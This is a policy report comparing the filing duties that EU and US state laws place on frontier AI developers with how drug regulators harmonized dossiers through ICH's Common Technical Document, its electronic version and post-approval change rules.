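# Single-dossier harmonization in pharmaceuticals and finance as models for frontier AI compliance

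## What frontier AI developers must file, and with whom

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its developer trains it on broad data, and the same model can write software, answer biology questions or run inside another company's product. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators have set thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training. In California, New York and Illinois, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The European Union applies its main safety duties from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as much.

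Frontier developers, the companies that train these models, sell them across borders, but each regulator has authority only within its own jurisdiction. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating in the state, even in part. The EU's law covers models that a company places on the EU market. Congress has passed no federal counterpart, although the White House has urged it to override the state laws (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). A developer may therefore have to file documents about the same model with four governments.

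The four governments have much the same worries: that a model will help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out a cyberattack, or escape its developer's control. None of them requires a licence before release, and they rely instead on documents the developer writes. According to the findings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information, so disclosure had to become mandatory and standardized.

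Drug makers, listed companies and banks had to describe the same product, accounts or balance sheet to several regulators before frontier AI developers did. Regulators responded with a common drug dossier (the full set of documents a company gives a regulator about one product), partly merged accounting rules, and common bank reporting templates. How much any of these could help a frontier developer depends on what the developer has to file now.

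### The duties and their start dates

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four broadly worded obligations that the EU AI Act places on developers of the largest models: evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. The voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI explains in more detail how a developer can comply. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

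A signatory sends two main documents to the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The Safety and Security Framework is a standing account of how the company assesses and limits severe risks. The Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report) covers one model and explains why the company considers its risks acceptable.

The three state laws follow a single template. California's SB 53 came first. New York passed a rather different law in 2025, then rewrote it in March 2026 to follow California's, and Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. All three reserve their heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, the counterpart of the EU document, and a transparency report with each new model. It must also send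 a state agency a periodic internal-use summary, which covers catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models, including unreleased ones. A smaller frontier developer has to produce only a basic transparency report and incident reports.

For a large developer that has signed the EU Code, the duties are these:

| Document | Where | Trigger | Recipient | Public? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
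| Safety and Security Framework | EU | Standing document, with updates as appropriate | European AI Office | Summary only, where needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| Model Report | EU | Before the model goes on the EU market | European AI Office | Summary only, on the same condition | As above |
| Serious incident report | EU | A serious incident | European AI Office | No duty to publish | As above |
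| Frontier AI framework | California, New York, Illinois | Standing document, with updates | The public, through the developer's website | Yes, with redactions | California 1 January 2026; New York 1 January 2027; Illinois 1 January 2028 |
| Transparency report | California, New York, Illinois | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public, through the developer's website | Yes, with redactions | California 1 January 2026; New York and Illinois 1 January 2027 |
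| Internal-use summary | California, New York, Illinois | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: an office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois: Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | No | California 1 January 2026; New York and Illinois 1 January 2027 |
| Critical safety incident report | California, New York, Illinois | A critical safety incident | The same three agencies, plus the Illinois Attorney General | No | California 1 January 2026; New York and Illinois 1 January 2027 |
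| Disclosure statement (ownership, addresses, contacts) | New York, Illinois | Operating in the state; renewal every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner after a material change | The New York and Illinois agencies above | The state publishes a list of filers | 1 January 2027 |
| Independent audit report | Illinois | Every year | Illinois agency and Attorney General, in redacted form | Summary and redacted copy | 1 January 2028 |

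The EU and the three states take opposite approaches to publicity. In the EU, developers send the framework and the Model Report to a regulator, and the public sees a summary at most. In the three states, developers publish the equivalent documents on their websites, and the statutes do not require them to send the documents to an agency. The states do receive material on internal use and incidents directly, but they keep it confidential, and New York and Illinois both exempt it from public-records requests. A frontier AI "filing" can therefore be either a submission to a regulator or a web page, whereas a drug dossier is always a submission.

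Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, including its transparency report requirement. Only the framework and audit requirements start later, on 1 January 2028. In 2027, a large developer's transparency report must therefore summarise risk assessments made under a frontier AI framework that Illinois will not yet require. This should matter little in practice, because a developer of that size will already have published a framework for California.

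New York's Department of Financial Services opened a portal for disclosure statements on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Model A: a worked count

A hypothetical company with more than $500 million in annual revenue has signed the EU Code. It releases "Model A", trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, in the EU, California, New York and Illinois on the same day. Each kind of document counts as one filing per jurisdiction that requires it, whether the company submits or publishes it, so a quarterly summary counts once. Incident reports don't count, because the company may never have an incident to report.

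The number depends on when the release falls:

| | December 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Framework, Model Report (2) | Same (2) | Same (2) |
| California | Framework, transparency report, internal-use summary (3) | Same (3) | Same (3) |
| New York | None in force (0) | Framework, transparency report, internal-use summary, disclosure statement (4) | Same (4) |
| Illinois | None in force (0) | Transparency report, internal-use summary, disclosure statement (3) | The same three, plus framework and audit report (5) |
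| Total | 5 | 12 | 14 |

The number of duties in force rises from five to twelve on a single day in January 2027, and to fourteen a year later. Some filings are due after the duty takes effect, so the first quarterly summary may arrive after January 2027 and the first audit report after January 2028. A company that has an incident must notify two jurisdictions in December 2026 and four from January 2027.

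The EU figure is a minimum because it excludes the baseline duties on technical documentation and copyright policy that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU, frontier or not.

A December release of Model A does not retroactively require a transparency report in New York or Illinois, because the trigger in both laws is deployment. The next substantial modification of Model A would require one. The company largely decides what counts as substantial, since both the RAISE Act and SB 315 require the developer's own framework to explain how it determines that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

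Some of the fourteen filings can share the same text. One framework on the company's website can serve all three states. One transparency report can too, if its risk summaries are machine-readable, which only Illinois requires. The same internal-use summary can go to three agencies, though four summaries a year still means twelve transmissions. Counted this way, the company needs five different documents in December 2026, seven in January 2027 and eight in January 2028. The eight are two for the EU, three that the states share, two disclosure statements and one audit report. Most of the growth in the number of filings comes from sending or posting the same text under another law.

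If Model A had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the company would owe the two EU filings for it but no state transparency report. This case is common, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI that CSIS cites. As of May 2026, they put around fifteen models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations and three above 10²⁶. For the fifteen or so in the lower range, EU and state filing requirements hardly overlap.

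### Three remedies, and a portal

Governments can reduce this kind of duplication in three ways, and people often run them together under the word "harmonization".

A common format is an agreed order and layout for information. Each regulator still sets its own requirements and makes its own decision. For example, a model's biological-weapons tests would appear under the same heading in every filing, but the European AI Office could find problems with them even if a state agency did not.

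Common rules are agreed substantive requirements, so the same facts produce the same reported result everywhere. All four governments would use one definition of catastrophic risk and one way to measure it, so they would all classify Model A the same way.

Recognition means that one regulator accepts a filing or finding made under another regulator's rules. As introduced, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would treat a developer as having met the bill's publication requirements if the developer agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements.

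The state laws are already partly harmonized. They use the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. They also agree on what a developer must discuss, but not on what counts as dangerous. Each developer defines its own capability thresholds in its own framework, so two companies with identical test results could report different conclusions and both be in compliance.

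Unlike all three, a shared portal changes only where documents go. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed that states use an existing financial-regulatory platform to share confidential frontier AI safety reports securely. New York's office already has discretion to pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. The shared channel could help a state without its own frontier AI law learn of a risk. The count for Model A's developer would stay at fourteen, because Illinois would still require its own summary even if New York had forwarded an identical one.

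### What the overlap costs

Nobody appears to have published measurements of the money or staff hours these duplicate filings require. The evidence consists of lawyers' readings of the statutes, most written before New York or Illinois had received any filings.

The law firms' readings of the three state laws agree. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) concluded that existing compliance programs should accommodate Illinois's duties on frameworks, transparency and incidents "with only modest adjustments". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described the three laws as a de facto national standard, but warned that agencies, audit duties and whistleblower rules still differ by state. Cooley judged a harmonized approach to California and New York feasible. Law firms sell compliance advice, so predicting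 little extra work runs against their interest, which makes the prediction somewhat more believable, though it is still a forecast.

A company that writes its framework to New York's wording should also satisfy California and Illinois, with some extra drafting done once. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* called the frameworks that New York and California require identical, while METR says New York's must be more detailed. Both have a point. New York and Illinois list the same ten topics in the same order, and Cooley traces the New York requirements to California's text. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while an Illinois framework must describe how the developer "approaches" it.

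The audit costs more, but it is a new duty in one state and duplicates no other requirement. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires.

The EU filing differs more from the state filings than the state filings differ from one another. CSIS found that the European rules cover more models, require developers to assess more risks and count more kinds of harm than any state law now in force. For instance, the EU Code covers large-scale manipulation, which the states' definition of catastrophic risk does not include, so a developer cannot simply submit its California transparency report to the EU. The requirements for the standing framework are more alike. CSIS cites a 2025 comparison by researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance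 Initiative, who found a great deal of alignment between companies' published frameworks and the Code's safety measures. A developer could probably use one text for both frameworks, with additions for the EU, though nobody has reported how many hours that would save.

Even with a perfect common document, developers would face some separate costs. New York and Illinois each charge large developers a pro rata share of the cost of running their regimes, so a developer covered by both laws pays both charges. Both laws' duties also add to those under other law, and each of the three states can seek up to $1 million for a first violation. One false statement in a framework used in all three states could therefore expose a developer to up to $3 million in penalties. The states' requirements may also diverge further, because New York's office has rulemaking power that includes considering additional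 reporting or publication requirements, and California's agency has no similar power.

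## How one drug dossier serves several regulators

A drug maker needs separate approval in each market before it can sell a medicine there. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides. In the EU, the European Commission decides on the advice of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). In Japan, the health ministry decides after the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) reviews the evidence. Each regulator requires a dossier on how the company makes the drug, what the drug did in laboratory and animal tests, and what it did in people.

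Until 2000, each region required these facts to be arranged in its own way. Japan required a GAIYO, which organised and summarised all the technical information. Europe required summary tables and Expert Reports, in which specialists assessed the evidence, and recommended written summaries. The FDA had its own guidance on the format and content of a New Drug Application. ICH's *Organisation of the Common Technical Document for the Registration of Pharmaceuticals* (2000) was intended to replace these arrangements.

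Repeated trials were probably a larger part of the duplication than paperwork. Lee recounts in *What Is Past Is Prologue* (2005), a law student's comment on drug harmonization, that until 1985 the FDA would not approve a drug solely on the basis of foreign trials. A company could have to repeat a trial on new patients to establish what it already knew. A common layout could not have removed that requirement, and regulators worked on the evidence first.

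### A decade of agreeing on evidence

ICH, now called the International Council for Harmonisation, began in April 1990 as a joint project of regulators and drug industry associations from the United States, the EU and Japan. It issued nearly 30 guidelines in its first ten years, according to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021). Quality guidelines cover how a company makes a drug and checks its purity, safety guidelines cover laboratory and animal tests, and efficacy guidelines cover trials in people. The 1996 Good Clinical Practice guideline, for instance, lists the responsibilities of everyone involved in a trial, from the sponsoring company to the ethics board. In 1994, ICH also adopted the first version of MedDRA, a shared medical vocabulary that helps regulators count the same side effect under the same name.

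These guidelines were an incomplete set of common rules. By 2000 ICH judged that it had achieved considerable harmonization of technical requirements, but none in how companies organised the documents. Coghill reported in the trade publication BioWorld in 2001 that the ICH steering committee had taken up the idea of a common dossier only in July 1997. By then ICH had been working on the technical requirements for seven years.

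ICH develops a guideline in five steps:

1. A working group of experts agrees on a technical document, and its topic leads sign it.
2. All ICH members, including the industry associations, reach consensus on the document. The regulators alone then adopt it as a draft guideline.
3. The regulators consult the public in their own regions, and the working group considers the comments.
4. The regulators adopt the final guideline.
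5. Each country or region puts it into effect.

The regions sign no treaty, so a guideline has only the force that each region's own law gives it. According to Coghill's report, all three regions would accept the common dossier voluntarily until 2003, when Japan and Europe would make it compulsory. The FDA would then only "strongly recommend" it, because its rulemaking takes longer, and the American industry association PhRMA expected a US mandate in about 2005.

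### The five modules

ICH's steering committee recommended the Common Technical Document (CTD) to the three regions' regulators on 8 November 2000. The guideline, known as M4, divides an application into five modules:

| Module | What it contains | Who sets the format |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Administrative and prescribing information | Application forms, the proposed label and other regional documents | Each region |
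| 2. Summaries | A short introduction to the drug, then overviews and summaries of the quality, nonclinical and clinical evidence | ICH |
| 3. Quality | Data on the drug's ingredients, manufacture and testing | ICH, in guideline M4Q |
| 4. Nonclinical study reports | Full reports of laboratory and animal studies | ICH, in guideline M4S |
| 5. Clinical study reports | A table of all the clinical studies, then the full reports | ICH, in guideline M4E |

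Reviewers read Module 2 first. It opens with an introduction that should normally take no more than a page. The Quality Overall Summary and the overviews of the nonclinical and clinical evidence follow, and then the longer summaries of the individual fields. Suppose a drug damages rats' livers at high doses. The company files the complete study in Module 4. In Module 2, it enters the result in the toxicology table, describes it in the written summary, and discusses in the nonclinical overview what the damage might mean for patients. Reviewers in Tokyo and Washington will find each of these in the same place in the dossier.

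Any warning about the liver on the drug's label belongs in Module 1, where the two countries' versions may differ. ICH left the content and format of Module 1 to the regulators, and its diagram of the dossier marks the module as "not part of CTD". It gave no explicit reason, but its two examples, application forms and labels, suggest that it did so because these documents depend on local requirements. A form has to collect whatever a region's law demands, and a label has to follow local rules and suit the doctors and patients who read it, in their own language. Standardizing either would have meant changing the law in three places for a small part of the dossier.

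ICH specified the other four modules in detail. Margins had to suit both A4 and US letter paper, and ICH recommended 12-point Times New Roman for narrative text. Applicants should not rearrange the overall structure, but they may adapt individual formats within the nonclinical and clinical summaries if this makes the results easier to understand.

The Common Technical Document (CTD) guideline sets out how to organize data a company already has. ICH wrote that it is "not intended to indicate what studies are required". The CTD has a heading for toxicology, but a company has to consult other ICH guidelines and each region's own requirements to learn which toxicology studies to run. A regulator can still reject a drug with a perfectly arranged dossier because a study is missing or unconvincing.

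The CTD is a common format supported by partly common rules. Frontier AI regulators could copy the format fairly quickly, but they have no equivalent of the roughly 30 guidelines that support it. Under the state laws, each developer chooses its own capability thresholds.

Even the common modules are not fully interchangeable. In May 2025 ICH released a draft revision of the quality guideline, which the FDA published as *M4Q(R2) The Common Technical Document for the Registration of Pharmaceuticals*. The draft aims "ideally" to let a company submit a single version of the quality dossier across countries. Where a local law unavoidably requires more information, the company may add it directly in the relevant section. The word "ideally", 25 years after the original guideline, suggests that companies still tailor Module 3 to different regulators. The revision also covers changes to a drug after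 approval. These changes raise separate problems, as does the electronic version of the CTD, introduced in 2003.

### How much time it saved

Although the CTD is well established, there is little evidence of how much it saves. Caroline Loew of PhRMA, citing a study she did not name, told Coghill in 2001 that a company needed two to six months to reformat a US application for Europe. The CTD would remove most of that work. The figure comes from an association that had helped to create the format, covers only one conversion, and includes no costs. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies to file a CTD, said at the time that it could not determine how much time or money the format would save.

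If the estimate is right, the saving of two to six months was useful but modest. Lee cites research that put the path from preclinical work to approval at nearly twelve years, so the saving was between 1% and 4% of that time. A few months can still matter commercially because companies usually patent a drug well before approval, as Lee points out, and each day of delay is therefore a day of protected sales lost.

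Later timing data fit the idea that the common format made it easier to file in several places at once, although they cannot prove it. *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* covers 89 cancer therapies from 2010 to 2019. The FDA received the application a median of only 20 days before the EMA did. The reviews then took a median of 200 days at the FDA and 426 in Europe, where the European Commission's decision added about two months. By then, preparing a second application was no longer the main source of delay for most of these drugs, and a shared format can do little to speed up a slow review.

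*Harmonizing health* (Dangy-Caye, Mousset and colleagues, 2025) also covers poorer and fast-growing markets. It uses data from 14 multinational drug companies to measure the time between a drug's first approval anywhere and its submission in each of ten markets, including China, India, Brazil and Egypt. ICH membership was associated with shorter lags, but other changes in those markets over the same years could also have shortened them. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the CTD from that of the other requirements a country adopts when it joins ICH. Several of the paper's authors work for the drug maker Sanofi.

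### Same dossier, separate decisions

Regulators in different jurisdictions remain free to disagree about the same dossier. Kashoki and colleagues (2019), a team of FDA and EMA officials, measured how often their agencies disagreed on 107 applications for new medicines between 2014 and 2016. According to Paquet's summary, the agencies' initial decisions matched in 91% of cases. Agreement rose to 98% once the team counted resubmissions and re-examinations.

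Much of the early disagreement was due to timing. The FDA first declined eight drugs that the EMA approved, but later approved all eight, as Brennan (2019) reported in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*. For most of its second-round approvals, the FDA relied on additional data that the EMA had already received during its first review. Only two drugs ended with opposite outcomes. The EMA approved the fertility treatment corifollitropin alfa and the muscular dystrophy drug ataluren, but the FDA did not.

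When the agencies did disagree about whether to approve a drug, which type of approval to grant or which patients it should cover, the most common reason was that they reached different conclusions about whether the drug worked. The second most common, according to the EMA, was that they had reviewed different clinical data. Companies more often filed with the FDA first, so the EMA tended to see additional trials, or longer follow-up from the same trial.

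In a later case, the FDA and the EMA drew different conclusions from the same trial. The FDA approved glutamine for sickle cell disease in 2017, based on a trial in which treated patients made fewer hospital visits for painful crises than patients on placebo. Brennan reports that the EMA's committee considered the trial in 2019 and concluded that it did not show a reduction in crises or hospital visits.

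The 98% figure comes from a team that worked for the agencies it was comparing, covers only a short period, and leaves out important categories of biological medicines. It also doesn't cover drugs that a company submitted to only one of the two agencies. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, counted 347 new drugs that both agencies approved between 2013 and 2023, 185 that only the FDA approved, and 42 that only the EMA approved. The 227 drugs that only one agency approved don't all reflect disagreements, because some companies never applied to the other agency and some applications may still have been under review. But they do show that, even with a common format, many drugs are available on only one side of the Atlantic.

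Both agencies also follow ICH's technical guidelines, and an EMA official attributed the high rate of agreement to "expanded investment in dialogue and cooperation since 2003". Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement from before the CTD, so it would be a mistake to credit the CTD with the agreement. AI regulators who adopted only a common layout would have little reason to expect their conclusions to match 98% of the time.

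The FDA and EMA also seem to agree less when the comparison includes the type of approval, not only whether they approved the drug. Both agencies have a route for promising drugs with incomplete evidence, often a trial that measured tumour shrinkage rather than survival. The FDA calls it accelerated approval, the EMA calls it conditional marketing authorisation, and both require the company to produce further evidence afterwards. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* (Salcher-Konrad, Naci and Davis, 2020) examined 21 pairings of a cancer drug with a use, all of which had gone through this route at one agency or both. Most applications relied on identical main trials, yet in 57% of cases one agency treated the evidence as provisional while the other granted regular approval. The study deliberately sampled hard cases, so the percentage does not apply to drugs in general.

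Even when both agencies approve a drug, they may approve it for different patients, and for a patient, being outside the approved use can matter as much as the drug being unavailable. *Discrepancies in the therapeutic indications granted* compares the approved uses of 36 new cancer drugs from around 2020 to 2022 and finds notable differences for 15 of them (42%).

In *FDA first to global follow-on*, Kim, Urushihara and colleagues (2026) traced where differences between regulators arise. They took 36 cancer approvals that the FDA had granted early, and first in the world, between 2019 and 2023, and tracked them at the EMA and the Australian and Japanese regulators. By January 2025 the EMA had approved 28 of them, Australia 20 and Japan 15. The regulators largely accepted the same measure of benefit, but the EMA often used a broader group of patients or a later snapshot of the data, with a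 median difference of 136 days. Japan relied on analyses specific to its own population and used its standard route for 14 of its 15 approvals. Because all four agencies publish comparable review reports, the researchers could tell whether a disagreement lay in the patients, the measure or the date of the data, which nobody can yet do when two governments disagree about the same AI model.

Regulators sometimes disagree even when they have the same data. Companies can ask for special support during a drug's development through the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy programme and the EMA's PRIME scheme. *Considering Global Development* compares 176 products for which companies made such requests to both agencies, including requests under a related FDA programme for regenerative medicines. The agencies agreed on 63.6% of them. Of the 58 disagreements it examines more closely, only seven involved different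 data. In 13 of the 58, the main cause was a difference in how the agencies ran their programmes, and in four it was that patients in the two regions already had different treatments available. Disagreement is less surprising here because these decisions concern support rather than approval and rely on early evidence. Still, in 51 cases the agencies reached different decisions on the same data, often for reasons that a better dossier could not have removed.

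### Sharing the review

Once several regulators hold the same dossier, they can also share some of the work of reviewing it. The FDA's cancer centre started *Project Orbis* with Australia and Canada in May 2019. A company files a cancer drug application with the FDA and one or more partner regulators, and the regulators all review it at the same time. Brazil, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have since joined. The EMA is not a partner, though it meets the FDA regularly to discuss cancer drugs.

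The company signs a separate letter for each partner regulator, authorising the FDA to exchange information about the application. Each regulator still makes its own decision, so approval dates can differ between countries. Reviewers can work from a template called the Assessment Aid, which separates the data, the company's position and the FDA's assessment, so that a partner can tell the company's claims from the FDA's judgments.

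Project Orbis is still fairly small. According to the FDA, it produced 19 approvals in 2025, three for new products and 16 for new uses of existing ones. In total, the FDA's cancer centre approved 17 novel drugs and 38 new uses that year. The FDA's *OCE Regulatory Programs 2024* lists 23 Project Orbis approvals for the previous year.

A company may decide whether to file in a country for reasons unrelated to paperwork. *Project Orbis Participation in the Context of Evolving U.S. Drug Pricing Policies*, by Ringger and Wissinger, examines participation against the background of "most-favoured-nation" pricing, under which a low price abroad can pull down the U.S. price. It reports that approvals by several major regulators had declined relative to the FDA's over time. That does not establish pricing as the cause, but a company worried about having to lower its U.S. price has a reason to delay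 applying abroad, even when filing is easy.

The medium-sized regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which form the Access Consortium, can divide an application among themselves, so that one agency evaluates the quality data while another evaluates the clinical trials. The CTD's modules are convenient units for dividing the work. Each member then uses the combined evaluation to reach its own decision.

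Drug regulators call using another agency's work "reliance," and they do it to varying degrees. In a full review, as Dangy-Caye and colleagues define it, a regulator assesses the complete dossier for quality, safety and efficacy. In an abridged review, it builds on a trusted agency's assessment and concentrates on local requirements. In a verification review, it mainly confirms that the product meets set criteria, based on approvals elsewhere. Abridged and verification reviews both count as reliance but not as recognition, in which a regulator accepts another's decision in place of its own. Both kinds of review save time for the regulator and the company, which makes them attractive to agencies with few reviewers.

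Lee argued in 2005 that ICH would need to move towards mutual recognition, with one country approving a drug primarily because another had done so. Europe had moved from looser arrangements towards central decisions, and Lee thought that a weaker regime might fail. Twenty years later, the FDA and the EMA still evaluate applications independently, and ICH has expanded. Lee seems to have underestimated how much regulators and companies would value a common format even without a common decision.

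### Whose rules they are

Critics have long objected that ICH serves large drug companies and the regulators of rich countries. Lee, who did not oppose harmonization, called industry's concerns the predominant driving force behind it. Lee found companies' interest in lower costs behind nearly every public argument for harmonization, including faster access to medicines. The charge is easy to understand because the founding members were the regulators and research-based drug industries of three wealthy regions, while everyone else observed or stayed outside.

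Loew conceded in 2001 that many small biotechnology firms were hesitant about the CTD because of the up-front investment, but said they would save significantly in the longer term. Her answer works for a firm that later files in several regions, but a firm with one product and one market has to learn the new format even though it would never have needed a second one.

ICH's main reply is that it has changed its constitution. In 2012 it gave regulators the final say over guidelines, and in 2013 it began publishing more about its meetings and work plans. In 2015 it became a Swiss non-profit association and opened its membership. It grew from eight members and two observers that year to 25 members and 43 observers by June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). Makers of generic drugs now have a seat through their international association.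 Nigeria and South Africa joined as members in November 2025, as RAPS reported in *ICH announces new topics*.

However, new members have to accept the existing system before they get a vote on changing it. According to SBE News (2025), a national regulator must already apply at least three ICH guidelines before it can join: those on stability testing, the manufacture of active ingredients and good clinical practice. The original manufacturing guideline dates from 2000 and the original clinical practice guideline from 1996, when the founders wrote the rules. Newcomers can influence revisions, and the Assembly adopted a further part of the clinical practice guideline in June 2026.

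The reforms limit industry's role in adopting guidelines more than its role in drafting them. Only regulators can vote to adopt a guideline, but industry members join the consensus on the technical document before the public sees a draft, and they sit on the committee that recommends new topics. Some industry involvement is hard to avoid because companies run most of the trials and know what a requirement will involve. But it also gives them a say in which questions ICH takes up, and the regulators' later vote cannot fully correct for a topic being left off the agenda.

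Harmonization can benefit patients and regulators as well as companies. When a common rule makes a redundant trial unnecessary, patients do not have to be enrolled in it, and one of ICH's purposes is to reduce unnecessary animal testing. A dossier in a familiar order and a published assessment from another agency may help a regulator with few reviewers more than they help the FDA. The evidence is the weaker part of the case for ICH. The study that links membership to faster submissions in emerging markets uses data from large multinational companies and does not measure whether patients there could obtain or afford the drugs.

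## How drug dossiers are changed after approval

A drug dossier stays in use for as long as the drug is on the market. If the company moves production to another factory, switches suppliers or adds a warning to the label, it has to update the information it gave each regulator. Frontier AI developers also have to update their filings, on a faster schedule. Drug regulators had to work out how to track the current version of a dossier and which changes a company may make without asking first.

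### A dossier that keeps its history

Updates to paper dossiers were hard to follow. According to Loebel's history of electronic drug applications, *How Did We Get Here?*, an FDA reviewer in the 1990s who wanted to check a cross-reference had to request the right volume from storage, which could take several days. PDFs with links made this much quicker. But if a company replaced one PDF in a later submission, the only sign might be a sentence in the cover letter, and no software could assemble the current dossier.

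The electronic Common Technical Document (eCTD) tracks changes to a dossier with a table of contents that software can read. In version 3.2.2, which dates from 2008 and is still used by most regulators, the documents are mostly PDFs arranged in the CTD's five modules. With each submission, the company also sends the table of contents as a file in XML, a format that labels each piece of text so that software can identify it. The file lists a heading, a location, an identifier and an operation for every document. "New" adds a document, "replace" substitutes it for an earlier one, "append" adds to an earlier one, and "delete" marks an earlier one as no longer current. Every operation except "new" also points to the earlier document.

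After the original application, the company sends only what has changed. Suppose a company makes three submissions for the same drug:

| Submission | What the company sends | Operation | Current documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000: original application | Manufacturing process (A), stability report (B), extra purity test (C) | All new | A, B, C |
| 0001: larger mixing tank | Revised manufacturing process (D) | D replaces A | B, C, D |
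| 0002: extra test dropped | Only an XML entry | Delete C | B, D |

The reviewer's software reads the three XML files in order and displays B and D. A reviewer who opened only the latest submission would find no documents. A and C remain in the archive, so if patients report a problem with an old batch, the regulator can see how the company made the drug at the time. A frontier AI framework on a web page has no such record unless the developer keeps and labels the old versions.

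Each region writes its own XML definition for Module 1, the regional module. This complicates the software, but Loebel points out that a country can change its forms without going back to ICH. In 2022, 94% of all submissions to the FDA used the format.

### Eleven years of version 4.0

Version 3.2.2 makes some ordinary changes difficult, such as replacing one document with several when a company splits a trial protocol into a protocol and its amendments. Version 4.0 gives each document its own identifier and uses a separate record, called a "context of use", to place it under a heading in the dossier. An example from the contract research company IQVIA shows that this record also carries a status, such as active, and the identifier of any record it replaces.

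A company can use one document in several applications. If a supplier change affects ten drugs, a single submission can cover all ten. The company can also correct a document's label without sending the file again. Version 4.0 would also let regulators send their questions in the same format, although Japan and the United States left this out of their initial plans.

ICH approved version 4.0 in December 2015, and by mid-2024 no country required it. Japan was the first to set a firm deadline. Its regulator, the PMDA, began accepting the format in April 2022 and planned to accept nothing else for applications from April 2026, as 齋藤 (2025), in *eCTD v4 実装促進のための情報提供*, a PMDA presentation, explained. The trade site MedDeviceGuide gives 1 April 2026 as the date the mandate began. Elsewhere the deadlines have slipped, as an older copy of ICH's timetable on the website of Premier Research, a contract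 research company, makes clear:

| Regulator | Mandatory from: older timetable | Mandatory from: 2025 timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2026 | April 2026 |
| EU, centrally authorised drugs | 2026 | 2027 |
| United States | 2028 | 2029 |
| Canada | 2027 | 2029 |
| Switzerland | 2028 | 2030 |

Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA, EMA officials encourage companies to pilot eCTD 4.0* that officials repeated the EU and US dates at a conference in February 2026. On these schedules, Japan is the only one of the five with a mandate in force in late 2026. The FDA has accepted new applications in version 4.0 since autumn 2024. At the time of the conference, it was still building the function to let companies move existing applications to version 4.0 and hoped to finish by autumn 2026.

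The delay had several causes. Companies and regulators both needed new software, and the FDA abandoned at least one version of its review system and looked for another vendor. The pandemic put many plans on hold. The FDA had started the project in 2005 because it wanted one format for drugs, devices, food additives and tobacco, but it later built a separate format for devices, and the EU built another for clinical trials. The FDA also added some of version 4.0's features to its own Module 1, which left less reason to switch. EU member states have different laws and review tools and no shared store of documents, so one agency may not have access to a document that another holds.

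Companies weren't eager to switch while they had a choice, because the old version worked well enough. Japan received only 145 submissions in version 4.0 between April 2022 and mid-November 2025, and 23 of those were reference copies. A first common format for AI filings could be just as hard to replace once developers and regulators have built their systems around it.

Early users also found that details a human reader would ignore can cause problems in software. The PMDA objected to an en dash in a document title because its rules allow only the ordinary hyphen. When a drug's brand name changed during review, some companies sent the new name under a new identifier, so the system added a record instead of correcting the old one.

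### Which changes need permission

The eCTD records a change, but the company still has to find out whether it may make it. Regulators sort manufacturing changes by how likely they are to affect the quality, safety or effectiveness of the drug:

| Risk | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Major | The FDA must approve the change before the company sells drug made the new way | Type II variation: approval first |
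| Moderate | The company notifies the FDA, then waits 30 days or, for some changes, goes ahead at once | Type IB variation: notify, then wait 30 days |
| Minor | The company lists the change in its annual report | Type IA variation: make the change, then notify, usually within a year |

Japan has traditionally had two main levels for changes to approved drugs, approval in advance and notification afterwards. The same change, such as a new mixing tank, can therefore need approval in one country and only notification in another.

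ICH's guideline Q12, adopted in 2019, is meant to settle which details in a dossier matter enough that changes to them must be reported. It calls these details established conditions and defines them as legally binding information necessary to assure product quality. A company must tell the regulator if it changes an established condition, but it can change other details under its own quality system. For example, if the temperature in a reaction tank affects how many impurities form, but the stirring speed makes no difference within a wide range, the temperature limits would be an established condition and the exact stirring speed need not be. The company proposes the list, with evidence and a reporting category for each item, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

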